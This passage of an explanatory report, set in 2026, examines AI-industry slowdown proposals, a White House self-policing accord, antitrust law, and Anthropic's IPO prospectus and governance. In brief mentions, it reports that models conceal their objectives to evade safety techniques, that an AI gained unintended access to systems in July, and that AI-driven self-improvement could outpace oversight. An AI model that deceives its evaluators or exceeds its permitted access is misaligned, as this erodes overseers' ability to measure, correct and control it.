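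Amodei may have had a commercial motive, since a slowdown suits a company that a rival has just overtaken, and he published his call nine days after Astra went on sale. But Anthropic was still well ahead in revenue, earning at a rate of more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. Altman also endorsed the call, although his company had just launched the successful model and he had the opposite commercial interest. Neither man committed his company to anything, so their agreement is little evidence of what either would have given up.

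### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on September 29. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Musk for SpaceX. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company's main commitments are to set up internal controls, work with an independent auditor who assesses whether the controls are effective, and form a board committee that evaluates the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against AI gaining unintended access to systems, as had happened in July.

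The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and planned to appoint about ten people to oversee it. The signers left open whether the commitments would become law. Until that happens, a company that ignores the accord risks embarrassment but not a fine. However, if a company advertises controls it doesn't have, a regulator could accuse it of deceiving the public.

None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. Trump used the same occasion to support the rapid expansion of data centres. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan doesn't expect the accord to slow the race, because an audit doesn't reduce the reward for arriving first. Amodei said the same day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

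The audits could still be useful later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an agreement to go slower can fail if companies take too long to discover that a rival is secretly racing. Auditors already familiar with each company's internal records could shorten that time. They would have to check what the company is training and how fast, as well as whether its safety controls work.

### What competitors may agree under antitrust law

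American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree to limit how fast they develop AI, even if their leaders can sign an accord together. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally treat a bare agreement to limit output as illegal in itself, whether or not it did any good, and customers who lose money because of one can sue for three times their losses. A pact in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each held back their next model for six months would look a lot like an agreement to limit output.

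Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous and said the engineers should take it to Congress.

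In 1969 the US Justice Department brought a case that more closely resembles a slowdown in AI research. It accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. The carmakers allegedly kept a useful safeguard from the public, whereas AI companies would be holding back something they consider dangerous. A court might find that difference important, but the companies couldn't count on it.

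Competitors have more freedom if they stop short of such a pact. They can jointly lobby the government for a rule that binds them all, as the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" did. They can write common safety tests, though courts usually weigh the benefits of such joint work against the harm to competition. They can warn one another about attacks and failures if they leave out prices and launch plans. Any company can also pause on its own and hope that others follow, as long as it hasn't agreed with them to do so.

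The difficult cases lie between agreeing on a common test and agreeing on a common launch date. The companies would have a good chance of defending an agreement on a test for dangerous hacking abilities if it were open to every developer and each company decided what to do with its own result. If they also agreed not to sell any model that failed, the agreement would be harder to defend, though evidence that the test measures a real danger would help. An agreement on how much computing each company may use for training would be harder still.

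Even a public offer to slow down can create antitrust risk. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to invite its only competitor to end a price war. A chief executive would have reason to consult a lawyer before telling investors, "We will delay our next model if OpenAI delays theirs."

The government can remove much of this risk. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The president can already arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence under the Defense Production Act, and companies that follow them get a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 for medical supplies. A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a plan, but a favourable answer doesn't stop customers from suing. Trump's signature on the September accord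 isn't an exemption. So the companies are partly right that they need the government's help to slow down together, but antitrust law doesn't prevent any of them from slowing down first.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus describes some of the same dangers as Amodei's essay. The company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that people within the company share this concern. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The company also tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended.

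Anthropic uses its models to build their successors, and it warns investors that it might not notice a large acceleration in its own progress until afterwards. If capability then outpaced its safety measures, it might not be able to assess the resulting risks properly. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes this passage along with a warning that flaws in one version of Claude could pass into the next and compound. If Mowshowitz is right that the business plan centres on AI that improves AI, Anthropic is telling investors that it depends on a process that could speed up without its knowledge.

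The prospectus matches the safety policy on whether Anthropic would slow down without its rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but wants the rest of "Pacing the Frontier" to apply across the industry. He thinks the company also plays down the danger and how much it would be willing to give up for safety. This is nearly the opposite of the accusation that Anthropic used doom marketing for Claude Mythos Preview.

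The State of AI is only partly right to argue that a warning in a prospectus means more than one in a speech, because managers are legally liable for what they tell investors. A company can get into trouble for leaving out a serious risk but seldom for listing one that never happens, so its lawyers have every reason to list them all. Anthropic's long list of dangers is therefore weak evidence of how worried it is. The lack of any promise to slow down unilaterally is better evidence of what it intends to do, because shareholders could use such a promise against the company if it changed its mind.

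The risk section runs to about 69,800 words, or 30% of the filing, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). Chakravorti objects that Anthropic counts how AI might harm its shareholders but not how it might harm everyone else. In the earlier hospital example, the company would have to tell investors about the $300 million it expects to lose from lawsuits and departing customers, but not about the $2.7 billion in losses that hospitals and patients would bear.

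A prospectus is written for investors, so Anthropic isn't hiding anything by leaving that second figure out. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harm to others, including workers who lose skills by relying on AI. He maintains a register of such harms, so he has a stake in the idea, but it would fill a gap. Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, already requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe efforts more than results.

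### Who can make Anthropic put profit first

In most listed companies, shareholders can vote out directors who give up too much profit. That would be almost impossible at Anthropic. The company states on the cover of its prospectus that a single special share, held by a company the seven founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and that ordinary shareholders have no vote on the board seats the outside trust fills. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that.

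The law also lets directors of a public benefit corporation refuse a profitable deal, because they can weigh other people's interests against the price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Twitter as an example of a company whose directors lacked this freedom. They would have broken their duty to shareholders by turning down Musk's very high offer in 2022, even if they thought he was the wrong owner.

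But that freedom doesn't oblige the board to choose safety. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that experts see wide leeway in how Anthropic measures its benefit to society. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue a board for failing to balance these interests, and at a listed company they must hold about $2 million of shares or 2% of the total, whichever is less. If criminals used Claude to attack a hospital, the hospital couldn't sue on this ground unless it held that many shares. Even then, a court would generally accept the board's decision if the directors were well informed and had no personal interest in it.

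Shareholders can still put pressure on Anthropic by selling. A lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money for computing and would reduce the value of employees' shares. Most of the founders' wealth is also in the company. Sharma suggests that investors should find out whether the people who can stop a release would keep that power after Anthropic misses a revenue target. The legal structure would let them keep it, but when the shares went on sale, Anthropic had not yet missed a target as a listed company.

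### The share sale

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, above its expected range, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The public offering raised about $93.5 billion before fees, with $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price, as Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20. The company's total proceeds were about $117.6 billion before fees.

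*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading, up 17%, although American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows. Anthropic would have received nearly $20 billion more if it had sold at that closing price. The warnings of catastrophe and Amodei's call for a slowdown had not deterred investors.

Share prices don't show that investors think the danger is small. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* asks its title question as a joke, but the question has a serious answer. Suppose an investor believes there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and that an Anthropic share is worth $100 otherwise. The investor could keep $100 in cash instead, but the cash would be useless in the same disaster. The share is therefore worth $100 in cash whether the chance is 10% or 1%. Share prices can reflect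 the risk of a failure that would ruin Anthropic alone, such as a huge lawsuit, but they are almost no guide to the risk of a disaster that would ruin everyone.

### Too reckless or too protective

On November 18, the day before trading began, signers of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), they objected that the company warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organisers also criticised the company for dropping its promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

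The first complaint matches what Anthropic told its own investors, so the company can hardly dispute the facts, though it can dispute the conclusion. Anthropic may be unsafe and still be safer than any of its competitors, which is roughly what the Future of Life Institute's graders concluded. The signers also had different reasons for signing. Some were safety researchers, while others want AI development to go faster, so the number of names doesn't measure support for any one policy.

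Amodei spoke at the stock exchange the next morning. He said that an "obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start and would make a gigantic difference to how AI turns out, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026). His remarks don't answer the charge that the company is racing, which Anthropic addresses more fully in its safety policy, where it argues against stopping alone.

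Other critics worry that a slowdown would favor the big companies too much. Chen (2026) argues in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that the largest developers have used Amodei's call to present themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules, and that smaller competitors would struggle to bear the cost of those rules. Chen also reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass AI safety laws without shielding the leading companies from competition. Some smaller developers were already unhappy in August that the government was keeping its framework for frontier models private after discussing it with the largest developers.

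Fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. An audit that costs $20 million a year would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. A rule can avoid this by applying only to models above a certain capability, which few small companies could train.

Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on what it limits. If nobody may release a model above a fixed capability, the leaders have to stop there while the others catch up, and customers get several equally good models. If each company may increase its computing by no more than a fixed percentage a year, the leaders keep their advantage for as long as the rule lasts. Licences could be worse for newcomers, especially if existing companies help write the conditions. A company can support a slowdown in general without specifying which of these it means, and none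 of the public calls that autumn settled which was meant.

A limit on Anthropic and OpenAI would help Chinese developers of open models unless it applied to them too. Days before "Pacing the Frontier", several companies signed a statement defending open models, but Anthropic didn't. It said it had never called for a ban on open models, but wanted a crackdown on competitors who train models on other companies' outputs on a large scale. That policy might reduce misuse, and it would also protect Anthropic's sales.

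If each company would slow down only when its rivals do, a rule that binds all of them can make everyone safer, even if some support it because it also keeps newcomers out. A legislature could adopt the speed limit in the companies' proposal without the licences.

### What each company gave up

OpenAI's 16-day delay of Astra probably cost it money. The company was earning at a rate of about $40 billion a year, or $110 million a day. If Astra would have raised that by 10%, which is a guess, the delay cost about $175 million, which is small next to the company's operating loss for the quarter. The other paused work could have cost more or less than that.

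Altman's decision not to sell OpenAI shares in 2026 might have been more expensive. Anthropic raised $117.6 billion by selling about 8% of the company, and the same percentage of OpenAI would have been worth roughly $100 billion at its last private valuation. OpenAI doesn't lose that sum by waiting, but if it later has to accept a price 5% lower, it will receive $5 billion less for the same shares. It might equally get a higher price. OpenAI, whose losses exceed its revenue, may also have had reasons unrelated to safety for not publishing a prospectus.

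The companies gave up nothing by signing "Pacing the Frontier". The White House accord will require them to pay auditors and will take up some of their directors' time. Amodei's essay required little of Anthropic, but it did carry one risk. Anthropic notes in its prospectus that people who sue the company may quote its own statements about the dangers of AI.

Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock, worth about $75 billion at the sale price, to a fund for public benefit, and its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. These promises are by far the largest sacrifice, and a company that cared only about money wouldn't make them. But they aren't tied to any release, so they add no penalty for releasing a dangerous model. The fund will be worth more if Anthropic's shares go up, so whoever spends the money will have an interest in the company's growth too.

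The two companies have not made public several facts that would help to judge them. OpenAI knows when it had planned to launch Astra, which projects it stopped in August, when they resumed, and what persuaded it that the model was ready. Anthropic knows whether Fable 5.2 was the model it had considered using against Astra, whether the safety evaluation or the date of the share sale moved the launch, and whether it shifted any computing power from capability to safety after September 12.

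Some of this may become public in court, or through the auditors if the companies let them publish. Anthropic now has to report its results every quarter, so the public will see how much it spends on research, but it won't have to say how much of that goes to safety.
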